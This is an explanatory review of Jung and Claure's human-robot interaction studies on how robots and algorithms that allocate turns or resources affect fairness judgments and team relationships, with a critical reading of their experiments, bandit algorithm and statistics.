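# Malte Jung and Houston Claure's research on fairness when robots and algorithms allocate resources to people

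## The question, and the first test with a robot arm handing out blocks

Malte Jung and Houston Claure study human-robot interaction, particularly what happens among people when a machine decides who gets what. In their usual example, a factory robot brings parts to two workers assembling an engine. One worker is experienced and fast, the other is inexperienced and slow, and when the robot brings a part to one, the other has to wait. Whom should it help? *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2018) described a robot that helps the slow worker and asked how people would want it to decide. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) left the robot's choice open and asked how it should take expertise into account.

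If the robot favors the fast worker, the pair will probably finish more engines today. But the slow worker spends time waiting, gets less practice, and may come to resent the robot, the fast worker, or both. That matters because a team's ability to keep working together over time, which Claure and colleagues call team viability, can decline even while the team is productive.

Jung is an associate professor of information science at Cornell University and directs its Interplay Research Studio, according to the notice for his talk *Machine-Mediated Teamwork* (2025). His team has recently been testing robotic laundry and bell carts in the university's hotel, according to IDEO's *Designing Robots in the Wild* (2026). Claure was his doctoral student in mechanical engineering at Cornell and then moved to Yale. *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot*, by Claure, Narcomey and colleagues,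 still listed him at Yale in March 2026. Jung co-authored the Cornell studies but not the Yale ones.

### Fair shares and fair procedures

Researchers who study fairness at work distinguish distributive fairness, the fairness of the shares people get, from procedural fairness, the fairness of how those shares are decided. Both terms can refer to how fair something is or how fair people feel it to be. A person can find one fair and the other unfair. The slow worker might think it wrong to get a third of the parts and still accept that the robot measured everyone's speed the same way. The same worker might get exactly half and be annoyed to learn that the robot had tossed a coin each time.

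What counts as a fair share is a further matter, and here the main candidates are equality and equity. Under equality everyone gets the same. Under equity people get shares in proportion to what they contribute, an idea that goes back to the equity theory of J. Stacy Adams in the 1960s. Adams held that people compare what they put in and get out with what others put in and get out, and that they will spend effort or money to correct a mismatch. In the factory, equality means half the parts for each worker, and equity means more for the fast one. (Helping the slow worker because that worker needs it follows neither rule.)

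In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (2023), Claure, Kim and colleagues review earlier research on allocation by people. Giving high rewards to good performers and low rewards to poor ones tends to raise productivity, but it can have the opposite effect when nobody can tell who contributed what or when the task demands a lot of cooperation. Equal shares are associated with more solidarity and harmony in the group. People also react to shares they think unfair in ways that cost them money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Many players reject low offers. An allocation rule that seems efficient can therefore lose some of its efficiency once people respond to the shares they receive.

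Most research on fair algorithms concerns those that help make one-time decisions about people, such as decisions on loans, university admissions and job interviews. Claure (2024), in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*, contrasts these algorithms with robots. A robot on a shared task decides again every minute or so, and the people around it can watch a pattern build up. By the tenth delivery, the slow worker has a view about what the robot is doing and can compare the next delivery with it.

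The second difference, which seems the more important, is whose relationship is at stake. A rejected loan applicant has a grievance against the bank and probably never meets the applicant who got the money, whereas the two factory workers stand side by side. Fleischman (2023) reported in *Tetris reveals how people respond to an unfair AI algorithm* that most studies of algorithmic fairness look at the algorithm or its decision, whereas Jung wanted to look at the relationships among the people the decision affects. One example Jung and colleagues use is an algorithm that gives a recent hire a pay raise. That is a single decision, much like a loan, but the hire's colleagues will hear about it and will keep working alongside the hire.

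### The tower experiment

To study this in a laboratory, Jung, Claure and four co-authors designed a task in which a robot hands things out to people who depend on each other. They published it as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal version in 2020. They called the experiment exploratory and presented it mainly as a demonstration of the method.

They recruited 124 people, mostly students (the median age was 21), and seated them in 62 pairs in front of a KUKA youBot, a small robot arm with a gripper. Jung and colleagues chose the arm partly because it has no face, eyes or voice. Earlier studies had shown that robots can change how a group of people gets on, but those robots had humanlike features or behavior, such as speech. This one picked up wooden blocks from behind it and placed them in front of one person or the other.

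Each pair had 20 blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could. In each round the robot gave one block to one participant, who had to place it before the next round began. The two could talk and plan freely, but they could not pass blocks to each other. In the equal condition each person got 10 blocks. In the unequal condition the person in the right-hand seat got 13 and the person on the left got 7. The experimenters assigned the seats at random, so the larger share did not depend on stacking skill.

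The participants believed otherwise. The experimenter introduced the robot as autonomous and told them that it had learned from hundreds of earlier teams, and that it would give each block to whoever it thought could best help the team at that moment. To make this believable, the experimenter ran a fake calibration. Each participant picked up a block three times with each hand in front of a Kinect camera, then recited a line of "Mary had a little lamb" three times into a microphone. Neither device was working. An experimenter operated the robot remotely, a technique that researchers call Wizard of Oz control, and the blocks went out in an order that Jung and colleagues had fixed beforehand. With R for the right-hand seat and L for the left, the orders were these:

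| Condition | Who got each of the 20 blocks |
|---|---|
| Equal (10/10) | R L R L R R L L R L R R L L R L R R L L |
| Unequal (13/7) | R L R L R R R L R L R R R L R L R R R L |

The two orders differ only at the seventh, thirteenth and nineteenth blocks, which makes the manipulation fairly gentle, at least as far as the blocks go. The conditions are identical for the first six rounds. After that, the main difference a participant could notice is in the streaks. In the equal condition, each person sometimes gets two blocks in a row. In the unequal condition, the right-hand person gets three in a row three times, and the left-hand person never gets even two in a row.

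After the building task, participants filled in a survey that included questions about their partner. Jung and colleagues adapted these questions from a questionnaire made for studies of negotiation. One asked whether the activity had made the participant trust the other person. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two partners' answers into a team score.

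Team members' liking for their partners averaged 6.16 in the 32 equal teams and 5.65 in the 30 unequal teams. A gap that large would rarely turn up by chance (p = .006). It equals 0.73 standard deviations, which is sizable for an experiment in social psychology, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.2. The unequal teams still tended to like their partners, since 5.65 is well above the middle of the scale.

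Tower height did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = .11). Claure and colleagues later wrote that the robot's distribution "does not influence the team's performance", which is stronger than the result allows. With about 31 teams per condition, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of around 0.7 standard deviations or more. The test statistic implies a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Unequal shares may have had no effect on tower height, or a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect. In a 2024 summary of the tower task and a later Tetris study, Claure wrote instead that unfair allocation could cause tension and "affect team performance", but the tower task does not support that claim about performance either.

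Jung and colleagues also analyzed the video, and they describe one 19-second exchange in detail. Both participants are waiting for the next block. At nine seconds, the woman on the left lays her open hand on the table. At twelve seconds, the robot puts the block down in front of the man on the right. She presses her lips together, and the corners of his mouth turn down. She pulls her hand back, he gives her an awkward smile, and by the fifteenth second both are smiling. Then he places the block. The researchers interpret this as a small rejection followed by a repair, with the man embarrassed at having been favored.

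It persuasively describes how an arm with no face can make two people feel awkward with each other. It is weaker evidence about *unequal* shares, because the same thing could happen in either condition. In both, the first four blocks strictly alternate and the fifth goes to the right, so anyone on the left would expect the sixth, but it goes to the right again. Jung and colleagues do not say which condition this pair was in.

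### The payments, and who was unhappy

The experimenters asked about the "mere distribution of resources by a robot", but the blocks also affected how much money each participant got. Before they started, participants heard that the team could earn a bonus of up to $10, depending on the height of the tower, and that the two would split it according to how many blocks each had placed. When the tower was finished, the experimenter told every pair, whatever they had built, that it ranked in the 89th percentile and had earned $8. Equal pairs got $4 each. In unequal pairs, the right-hand person got $6 and the left-hand person $2. Participants filled in the survey only after this.

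When participants in the unequal condition rated their partners, they had just seen one of the two receive $6 and the other $2. Under the announced rule, 13 and 7 blocks should have earned $5.20 and $2.80, so the experimenters turned a 65/35 split of the blocks into a 75/25 split of the money. Being paid only $2 might well have bothered a participant who didn't mind getting three fewer blocks than an even share.

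So the experiment cannot separate the effect of the blocks from the effect of the pay. Surveying participants before the payout would have helped, but not enough, because they knew from the start that each block was worth part of the bonus. A clean comparison would have paid both partners the same however the blocks were split. Jung and colleagues chose their design to model work in which rewards depend on both the team's success and each person's contribution, as they do in plenty of real work. The experiment holds up reasonably well as a study of a robot whose choices determine people's earnings. Jung and colleagues concluded, however, that handing out blocks unevenly is enough by itself to worsen a relationship, and the experiment does not show that. They do not mention the payments as an alternative explanation in the preprint's discussion or conclusion.

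The cover story also makes the result harder to interpret, because participants thought the robot gave blocks to whoever could help the team most. A person who got few blocks therefore had reason to take that as a judgment of their ability. In answers to the open questions, some participants readily supplied reasons for the robot's choices. One attributed them to "my gentleness" in handling the blocks. Another thought the robot had at first held an admission of inexperience against the person who made it, then warmed to the pair's ideas, and said it "did a good job being responsive". The robot was in fact only following a list of Rs and Ls. The unequal split should even have looked equitable under its supposed rule, which gave more blocks to the more useful builder. Satisfaction still fell, perhaps because people dislike unequal shares even when given a justification, or perhaps because this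 particular justification was insulting. The experiment had no condition with an unexplained split, which would help to distinguish these explanations. No pair got its blocks from a person either, so the result does not show that it mattered that the allocator was a machine.

Because the scores are averaged within each team, a half-point drop could mean that the left-hand people rated their partners a full point lower while the right-hand people felt fine, or equally that both gave ratings half a point lower, the favored ones out of embarrassment. These are different social problems, and the published scores can't show which occurred. Jung has since described the first, telling Fleischman that whenever the robot appeared to favor one participant, "the other one got upset". He may well have seen that in the room or on the video, but the preprint contains no count of such reactions, and in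 the one exchange it describes at length, both people look uncomfortable.

Later citations also overstate the result in another way. In their 2026 paper, Claure and colleagues cite the tower study for the claim that people have "strong negative fairness responses" to a robot that allocates with a bias. The preprint reports how satisfied people were with their partners but gives no ratings of distributive or procedural fairness, so we can only guess whether participants thought the robot was unfair.

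### The designer's dilemma

Jung and colleagues conclude from the drop in satisfaction that anyone who programs such a robot faces a dilemma. To get the best result on the immediate task, the robot should help whoever can make the most of its help. That will usually mean unequal shares, which may damage the relationships that the team's later performance depends on. For this link between relationships and later performance, Jung and colleagues rely on research about teams in organizations, which connects good relationships and cohesion to performance. Their own pairs worked together only once, for at most 45 minutes, so the long-term harm to performance is an inference.

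The short-run gain is an inference too. Because seats were assigned at random, the better builder got the extra blocks only about half the time, so the experiment could not show what a team gains when a robot favors skill. The dilemma is still plausible, and the factory example alone is reason to expect it. But measuring how steep the trade-off is requires a robot that learns who is better at the task and acts on it, while the designer controls how unequal the shares may become. Claure, Jung and three co-authors next built an algorithm for this, with a guaranteed minimum share for each person.

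## An algorithm that guarantees each teammate a minimum share

A robot can favor the better worker only after it learns who that is, which it does by giving each worker parts and recording the results. Each part it gives the slower worker as a test reduces the team's output, but without such tests it may be wrong about who is slower. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay out differently. In the basic version, described in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm picks one of K options in each of T rounds and collects a reward. Each option has a fixed average reward that the algorithm doesn't know, and in each round it learns only about the option it picked.

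Claure and colleagues made each teammate an option and the teammate's skill the unknown average. They started from a standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule (UCB). Before each turn the algorithm computes an index for every person i and gives the turn to whoever has the highest:

$$UCB(i) = \hat{\mu}(i) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n(i)}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}(i)$ is the person's average reward so far and $n(i)$ is the number of turns the person has had. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for someone with few turns and shrinks as the turns add up. A person can therefore get the next turn either by having done well or because the algorithm has little data on them. (The formula printed with the algorithm divides a person's total reward by the number of turns that everyone has had, which would make anyone with few turns look unskilled. The proof divides by the person's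 own turns, and that must be what the researchers meant.)

Over a long task, this rule gives weaker people very few turns. Suppose two players average 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With no minimum share, the paper's analysis caps the weaker player's expected turns at roughly $16 \ln T / \Delta^2$, where $T$ is the total number of turns and $\Delta$ is the gap of 0.2 between the players' averages. In a million turns, the weaker player would get at most about 5,500, or 0.6%. That suits a gambler choosing between slot machines, but a worker who gets 0.6% of the parts has almost nothing to do.

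The neglect takes time to develop, though. Over 30 turns, the length of Claure and colleagues' later game, the bonuses are much larger than the gap in skill. If both players perform steadily at their averages, the same formula gives the weaker one about 12 turns.

### Reserved turns

The strict version of the algorithm first gives each person one turn, so that everyone has an average result. It then divides the rest of the task into blocks of 1/v turns, where v is the minimum share. Each person has one reserved turn per block, in a position the designer fixes in advance, and the UCB rule assigns the remaining turns. The algorithm also includes results from reserved turns in the averages, so those turns help measure each person's skill.

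With two players and a minimum of 25%, a block has four turns. Claure and colleagues reserved the first for one player and the third for the other, leaving the second and fourth free. If the algorithm gives both free turns to the stronger player, that player gets three of the four. At 33%, a block has three turns and only one is free. At 50%, no turns are free, so the players alternate whatever the algorithm learns about their skill.

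This guarantee holds throughout the task. After t turns, each person has had a share of at least v − 1/t.

The stochastic version assigns the guaranteed turns at random instead of on a schedule. On each turn, the UCB rule chooses with probability 1 − Kv, and otherwise the algorithm picks one of the K people at random. Everyone's chance of getting any given turn is at least v, but the minimum holds only on average. Over 30 turns with a 25% minimum, a player whom the UCB rule never chose would get seven or eight turns on average, but four or fewer in about one game in ten. Claure and colleagues used the strict version with people to avoid this variation.

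Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, independently arrived at nearly the same idea. Their algorithm gives a turn to anyone who has fallen too far behind a quota, and otherwise leaves the choice to whatever bandit algorithm the designer prefers. Turns that the bandit algorithm gives a weaker person count toward the quota, whereas the strict version by Claure and colleagues gives that person the reserved turns regardless.

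### What the guarantee costs

Researchers usually judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, meaning how much reward it loses compared with always picking the best option. Claure and colleagues used a different comparison. Their ideal strategy knows from the start who is best but has to honor the same reserved turns, so regret counts only the mistakes made on free turns. For the strict version they proved that

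$$Reg_T \le \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\left[\frac{16\ln T}{\Delta_i}\cdot\frac{1-Kv}{1-(K-1)v} + 2(1-Kv)^2\Delta_i\right] + O(K)$$

The sum runs over everyone who is not the best, and $\Delta_i$ is how far person i's average falls short of the best person's. The last term grows at most in proportion to the number of people. Most importantly, the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns, so the loss per turn shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer. The fraction containing v accounts for most of the effect of the minimum share. With two players, it equals 1 when there is no minimum, 2/3 at 25%, 1/2 at 33% and 0 at 50%.

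The guarantee improves as the minimum share rises, but regret doesn't include the performance lost by requiring that minimum. At 50%, regret is zero because neither the algorithm nor the ideal strategy has any choices left.

That cost is easy to work out for the two players above. Always picking the stronger one earns 0.6 per turn. The best strategy that respects the minimum earns 0.6(1 − v) + 0.4v, or 0.6 − 0.2v. The difference is 0.2v per turn:

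| Minimum share | Turns in a block | Free turns | Most that one player can get | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 2 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 33% | 3 | 1 | 67% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.10 |

At 50%, the team loses a sixth of what it could have earned, and the loss continues at that rate for as long as the task lasts. Patil and colleagues analyze this loss separately and show that regret against the usual benchmark can grow in proportion to the number of turns. Claure later wrote that the constrained algorithm has "similar regret bounds to the original unconstrained UCB". That is correct, but the two bounds measure regret against different benchmarks.

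The bound is also of little use for short tasks. Over 30 turns with the same two players and a 25% minimum, its main term is about 180, but the algorithm could lose at most about 3 on the free turns. The bound only drops below the largest possible loss after around 4,500 turns.

The minimum also reduces the expected total less in a short task, because the plain rule would have given the weaker player many turns anyway. Over 30 turns, an 18–12 split earns an expected 15.6 and strict alternation earns 15, about 4% less.

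The calculation also assumes that one person is worse at everything. Three of Claure and Jung's co-authors dropped that assumption in a follow-up without them, *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Cuellar and colleagues, 2020). Their algorithm considers the type of each task and applies the minimum to a person's share of all tasks combined. If the slow worker is good at wiring, the robot can meet the minimum by giving that worker the wiring jobs, without reducing the team's performance. In their simulations with two equally common tasks and each person better at one of them, raising the minimum did not reduce performance. When one task made up 90% of the work and the second person was better only at the other, performance fell once the minimum passed 10%.

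Chen and colleagues also tested the algorithm on people, using an online quiz about India and the United States. Each of the 37 pairs had one player from each country and took two quizzes, both with a minimum share of 33%. The pairs answered 56.4% of the questions correctly when the algorithm took the topic into account and 48.8% when it ignored the topic (p = .002). Among the 27 pairs who completed the survey, ratings of fairness and trust were not meaningfully worse when the algorithm considered the topic. Because the minimum stayed the same, the study shows the benefit of knowing what people are good at but not how much guaranteeing them a share lowers scores. This may still be the more useful result for a real workplace, since few workers are worse than a colleague at every part of the job.

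### A rival definition of fairness

A guaranteed minimum is only one possible meaning of fairness here. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) were thinking of applicants for loans or college places, and required that an algorithm never favor a worse option over a better one. Since the algorithm doesn't know at first which is better, it has to give both the same chance until the data show a difference.

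This also slows learning. With k options, an ordinary algorithm can start to guarantee useful results after a number of rounds proportional to k, but Joseph and colleagues proved that a fair one needs a number proportional to k³. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves a similar effect in a related setting, where regret must grow with the square of log T instead of log T.

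In the factory, the rule of Joseph and colleagues would treat the two workers alike until the robot was confident that one was faster, and would then allow it to give that worker everything. A minimum share forbids that allocation. Reserving a turn for the slower worker also breaks their rule, because the robot then chooses the slower worker over the faster one.

Neither rule produces equity, which would split the parts 60–40 between two workers who contribute in that ratio. Once the minimum-share algorithm has learned which worker is better, it gives the weaker worker the minimum and the stronger one the rest.

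### The Tetris trial

Claure and colleagues expected that a lower minimum would make weaker players trust the system less and find it less fair, but would raise team scores. They recruited 290 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed data from 282 of them (141 pairs). Each participant got a flat $1, so their share of turns didn't affect their pay, which avoids the main problem with the tower experiment.

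Each pair played one game of Tetris over the internet and tried to get the highest team score. The game had 30 turns of seven falling pieces each. One player controlled the pieces during a turn while the other watched. After pilot sessions, Claure and colleagues chose seven pieces per turn and a narrow board so that one player could not do all the setup while the other scored the points. The algorithm measured skill by a player's average score per turn and guaranteed each player a minimum share of 25%, 33% or 50%. The researchers told participants that a robot would decide who played, although there was no physical robot.

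Afterwards, the players used seven-point scales to rate how fair their own number of pieces was, how fair their partner's was, and how much they trusted the system to distribute the pieces well. The main analysis covers the weaker player in each pair, identified after the game.

Weaker players trusted the system more at 33% than at 25% (p = .037). They also trusted it more at 50% than at 25%, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .061). These results are too close to support a conclusion that 33% raises trust and 50% doesn't. The evidence for any effect on trust is also fairly thin. It rests on one question, and the overall test across the three conditions is weaker than reported. The paper gives F(2,138) = 3.172 with p = .025, but that F value gives a p of about .045. Claure and colleagues ran the same test on the two fairness questions and found no significant effect, and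 a standard correction for three tests would require a p below about .017.

Perceived fairness did not differ across the conditions. In an unplanned analysis, Claure and colleagues compared the weaker and stronger players within each condition. When the minimum was 25%, weaker players rated the fairness of their own share at 3.97 and stronger players rated theirs at 4.82 (p = .035). At 33% and 50%, the difference was not significant. However, the analysis found no interaction, meaning no reliable sign that the gap depended on the minimum. People who do worse at a game may just be a little less happy with their share.

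People did not see a smaller guarantee as less fair, and Claure and colleagues suggest that this was because participants were judging the procedure. The stated goal was a high team score, so giving more turns to the better player could seem fair even to the person who got fewer. One participant thought the system "was judging that the other player was much better than me" and that the partner therefore deserved more pieces. Another also noticed that the more competent player got more turns, but said that this "makes sense but was why it felt unfair". The survey questions covered only the numbers of pieces, so we can't tell from it which reaction was more common.

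A simpler explanation is that the conditions did not differ very much. At 33%, stronger players got only slightly more pieces than weaker ones. At 25%, weaker players got less than 30% of the pieces in several games, and Claure and colleagues attribute the lower trust to this and to longer waits. A player who gets none of the free turns watches 21 pieces fall between turns at 25%, and 14 at 33%. The researchers tried only one of the 12 possible arrangements of reserved turns at 25%, so the trial cannot separate the effect of a share's size from the effect of its timing. Claure later studied timing at Yale.

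For the same reason, the trial had no condition without a minimum. In pilot games, the plain UCB rule distributed the pieces much as the 25% version did, as the formula predicts for so short a game. The trial therefore compared only guarantees of different sizes. Later summaries don't make this clear. Chen and colleagues cite the trial as showing that trust "is significantly improved when a fairness constraint is satisfied", and Claure describes a significant effect on "users' trust in robots", without mentioning that it appeared only among weaker players and between two of the three conditions.

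Team scores did not differ significantly either. The median was higher with higher minimums, the reverse of what Claure and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that weaker players who got few turns may have stopped trying, since these players' average score per turn was lower with the 25% minimum. If they are right, favoring the better player makes the weaker one play worse.

But the same pattern could arise even if players tried just as hard. A player who starts with a few bad turns gets fewer chances to recover under the 25% version, and an average over eight turns depends more on luck than an average over fifteen. Since the researchers labeled players as weaker only after the game, the label partly reflects bad luck. Less practice may also have contributed, because scores rose during the game at both 25% and 50%, although the algorithm assumes that skill stays fixed. And since a higher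 minimum was expected to reduce a team's performance by only perhaps 4% in a game this short, the trial was unlikely to detect the reduction.

In all three conditions, participants believed that a robot was allocating the turns. Claure, Jung and their colleagues used a new version of the Tetris game to test whether people would react differently if a human allocated the same turns.

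## Does it matter whether the allocator is a human or an AI?

If a foreman rather than a robot handed out the engine parts and gave the fast worker nine of every ten, the slow worker might suspect favoritism or a grudge. The same split may be easier to accept from a robot, because it has no friends to favor, or it may be harder, because a machine is judging the person's work.

Claure, Jung and two co-authors compared human and machine allocators in the 2023 paper that introduced the term "machine allocation behavior". The term refers to the observable behavior that results when a machine decides how to share something of value among people. Examples include a robot arm handing a tool to one member of a maintenance team, and a humanoid robot turning to look at one person in a group, which gives that person attention that the others don't get.

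The term builds on a proposal by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, that scientists should study intelligent machines somewhat as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings. Companies often keep their code secret, and even someone who has the code may be unable to predict what the machine will do. The tower experiment illustrates why a machine's outward behavior deserves study separately from its causes. Participants reacted to a robot they thought was judging their ability, but it was following a list.

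Fleischman describes machine allocation behavior as the *effect* of a machine's decisions, which is imprecise. In the 2023 paper, the term refers to what the machine does, and the researchers set out to measure how that behavior affects people.

### Two expectations

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. For instance, people respond well to flattery from a computer, even though the flattery can't be sincere. If Reeves and Nass are right, an unfair share should hurt about as much from a machine as from a person.

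Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, gave reason to expect a difference for some decisions. In this online study, 228 people read about decisions affecting a worker, made by either a manager or an algorithm, and rated their fairness from 1 to 7. For tasks that seemed to need only mechanical skill, the ratings did not differ significantly. Assigning a factory worker to check a machine part scored 6.21 when a manager decided and 5.90 when an algorithm did. For tasks that seemed to need human judgment, people rated the manager's decisions much fairer. Choosing job applicants scored 5.78 with a manager and 4.20 with an algorithm, and evaluating a call-center worker scored 6.11 and 3.39.

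Lee had predicted that people would find the algorithm fairer on the human tasks, because it has no favorites. Some participants made that point, but more doubted that an algorithm could judge tone of voice or spot a good candidate with an odd résumé.

Deciding who gets the next piece in Tetris is probably closer to assigning maintenance work than to hiring, so Lee's results suggest little difference there too. But Lee's participants read about a single worker, with no colleague who got more, so her study could not show what two people think of each other after an allocator favors one of them.

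### Ninety percent of the turns

Claure and colleagues recruited 232 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and put them in 116 pairs. Everyone was paid $4 regardless of their share of the turns. The pairs played Co-Tetris, which adapts the game from the 2020 trial so that each turn is a single falling piece. After each piece, a pop-up told both players who would go next and showed a picture of the allocator, presented as either a human or an algorithm. The instructions described the human allocator as another Mechanical Turk worker, but the same program allocated every turn in both conditions.

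In some pairs, each player got half the turns. In the others, the program gave one player, chosen at random, 10% of the turns and the partner 90%. The player with the smaller share got one randomly placed piece in every batch of ten, so they might watch as many as 18 pieces fall between turns. Unlike the bandit algorithm, this program assigned turns without regard to skill.

Players noticed the inequality but underestimated it. Those with 10% of the turns guessed on average that they had controlled 23.5% of the pieces, and those with 90% guessed 70.2%. (The answer options started at 10%, so people with the small share could only err upward.)

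To measure closeness, the researchers showed each player seven pictures of two circles labeled "self" and "other". In the first the circles are apart, and in each later one they overlap more. Players picked the picture that best matched their relationship with their partner, then did the same for the allocator. They also answered four questions about distributive fairness and five about procedural fairness. The averages were as follows:

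| Measure | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 90% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to partner (1–7) | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.47 |
| Closeness to allocator (1–7) | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |
| Distributive fairness (1–5) | 2.81 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| Procedural fairness (1–5) | 2.80 | 3.41 | 3.47 |

The tower experiment's team averages don't show whether both partners felt worse about each other or only the one who got less. The closeness ratings from Co-Tetris help show this. The player with few turns felt more distant, while the favored player felt about as close to the partner as players in equal pairs did. Because Co-Tetris players received a flat payment, a difference in earnings can't explain this result, though it could explain the tower result.

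Both fairness ratings differed significantly between players with 10% of the turns and everyone else (p < .001). In unequal pairs, the partner who got more turns thought the procedure fairer, even though both partners had watched the same allocator make the same choices. People with 90% of the turns also rated their share at least as fair as people with half did, so these players weren't judging fairness by how close the split came to equality.

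Whether players thought the allocator was a human or an AI made no detectable difference to how they rated either kind of fairness. Among players with 10% of the turns, those who thought a human was allocating rated the procedure 0.15 points less fair than those who thought it was an AI, with a margin of error of about 0.25 points. For distributive fairness, the gap was 0.06 points, with a margin of about 0.3. The experiment can therefore rule out an effect as large as that of the share of turns, but not a small one.

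Some players may also have stopped believing the allocator was human. A stranger who made a decision after every piece, for five minutes or more, may have seemed mechanical. The researchers quizzed everyone on who the allocator was before the game and turned away people who failed twice, but they report no check afterwards.

If the result holds, it fits Reeves and Nass, and it also fits Lee if allocating turns counts as a mechanical task, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. It does affect how to read Jung's remark to Fleischman that "machines mess with the way we interact with each other". In this game, getting a small share distanced people from their partners, and there is no sign that this effect was weaker when they thought a person had chosen the share. Machines are worth studying here mainly because they make more and more of these decisions.

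### "Less likable"

Fleischman's article for Cornell opens with the claim that players who get fewer turns see their partner as "less likable", and Cosmos' *Unfair! When AI-controlled Tetris turns sour* repeats it. The claim seems to rest on the circles, which measure closeness, and a person can feel distant from an online stranger without disliking them. Players also rated their partners on 32 adjectives, which the researchers combined into scores for dominance and affiliation (roughly, how warm and friendly the partner seemed). Affiliation is the measure nearest to liking, and it did not differ significantly with the share of turns.

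Players' shares affected how they saw the allocator, contrary to another claim in Cosmos. People with 90% of the turns felt more than a point closer to it than people with 10%.

### Why unequal teams scored more

Teams with a 90/10 split averaged 896 points, and teams with an even split averaged 548. Claure told Fleischman this was because a team does better if a strong player gets most of the blocks, and because someone who plays 90% of the time gets better with practice.

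Practice is a plausible explanation. The explanation about strong players is less convincing, because the program chose the favored player at random, so the weaker partner got 90% of the turns about as often as the stronger one. Skill could still explain the gap if a strong player with nearly all the turns gains more points than a weak one loses. In the paper, Claure and colleagues suggest that partners with equal turns may have had clashing plans, with one clearing single rows while the other stacked pieces to clear several at once. A player with 90% of the turns can mostly carry out a plan alone. The teams could also choose how long to play after the first five minutes, and the analysis of team scores doesn't adjust for that.

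The statistics behind this result need some repair. The researchers report a difference of 193.9 points between unequal and equal teams, with p < .001. The standard error is 174.8, which gives a p of about .27, and the figure applies only to teams with the AI label. The other coefficients allow one to work out the average for each kind of team:

| Label on the allocator | Equal split | 90/10 split | Difference |
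|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 670 | 864 | 194 |
| Human | 444 | 930 | 486 |

Averaged over the human and AI labels, the advantage of unequal teams is about 340 points, with a standard error of about 122, and is statistically significant (p ≈ .006). The advantage looks larger under a human allocator, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2020 trial, by contrast, median scores were higher, though not significantly, when the algorithm guaranteed the weaker player more turns.

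The figures for individual players have a similar problem. Players with 10% of the turns scored 7.3 points per turn on average, those with half scored 10.1, and those with 90% scored 27.8. The regression coefficients reported with these averages are 228 and 754, far too large for points per turn. They look more like differences in *total* points, and a player with more turns would usually have a larger total. The averages suggest that favored players used each turn better, but scores in the favored group vary so much (the standard deviation is 49.9) that a few very good games may account for much of the difference.

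### The dominance result

The allocator's label seemed to affect only one result, how dominant players thought their partner was, and Claure and colleagues report that effect in opposite directions. According to the abstract and discussion, players who got 90% of the turns saw their partner as *less* dominant when the allocator was an AI than when it was a human. According to the introduction, they saw their partner as *more* dominant under an AI. The sentence in the results section agrees with the introduction, but the averages in the same sentence agree with the abstract. They are 1.28 under a human and −1.38 under an AI, on a scale where higher means more dominant.

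The regression is consistent with the introduction. Its coefficient for favored players with a human allocator is −2.81, and its general coefficient for the human label is −0.50. Together, they mean that favored players rated the partner's dominance about 3.3 points lower under a human than under an AI, whereas the printed averages show it about 2.7 points higher. The regression also adjusts for how much each player played, but that adjustment is far too small to explain the difference.

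Someone probably swapped the labels "human" and "AI", either in the averages, in which case the introduction is right, or in the regression, in which case the abstract is right. As printed, the regression shows almost no difference in dominance ratings between favored and unfavored players under an AI, and a difference of about 3 points under a human. Reversing its labels would match Fleischman's account, in which dominance ratings changed under an AI and stayed the same under a human.

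The same table contains other possible errors. The first three coefficients for dominance (−0.15, −0.15 and −0.50) are identical to the first three for affiliation, which is unlikely for two different traits. The researchers give p = .05 for the −2.81 coefficient, but its standard error of 0.98 implies a p of about .005. The discrepancy matters because they tested 14 combinations of label and share across seven outcomes, and only this one was significant. With 14 independent tests at the .05 level, there is about an even chance that at least one will be significant by chance alone.

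No correction seems to have appeared, and the researchers write that they do not have permission to share the data. The result is not reliable enough to cite in either direction until they clarify it.

In the discussion section of the Co-Tetris paper, Claure and colleagues suggest that people think of machines as objective, and may therefore take a small share from a machine as a sign that the partner isn't very good. This explanation is reasonable but doesn't settle the question, because one could as easily argue that a small share from a human makes the partner look weaker than one from a machine does. In his 2024 summary, Claure went further, writing that people who get more from an intelligent machine have "feelings of empowerment over their teammates". The Co-Tetris players rated their partner's dominance, but the paper reports no measure of how powerful the players themselves felt.

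### Comparisons outside the game

Other researchers have since run much larger comparisons of human and machine decisions, with mixed results. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Overall, people saw algorithmic decisions about hiring and managing staff as less fair than human ones and trusted them less. Lee found the same for tasks that seem to need human judgment.

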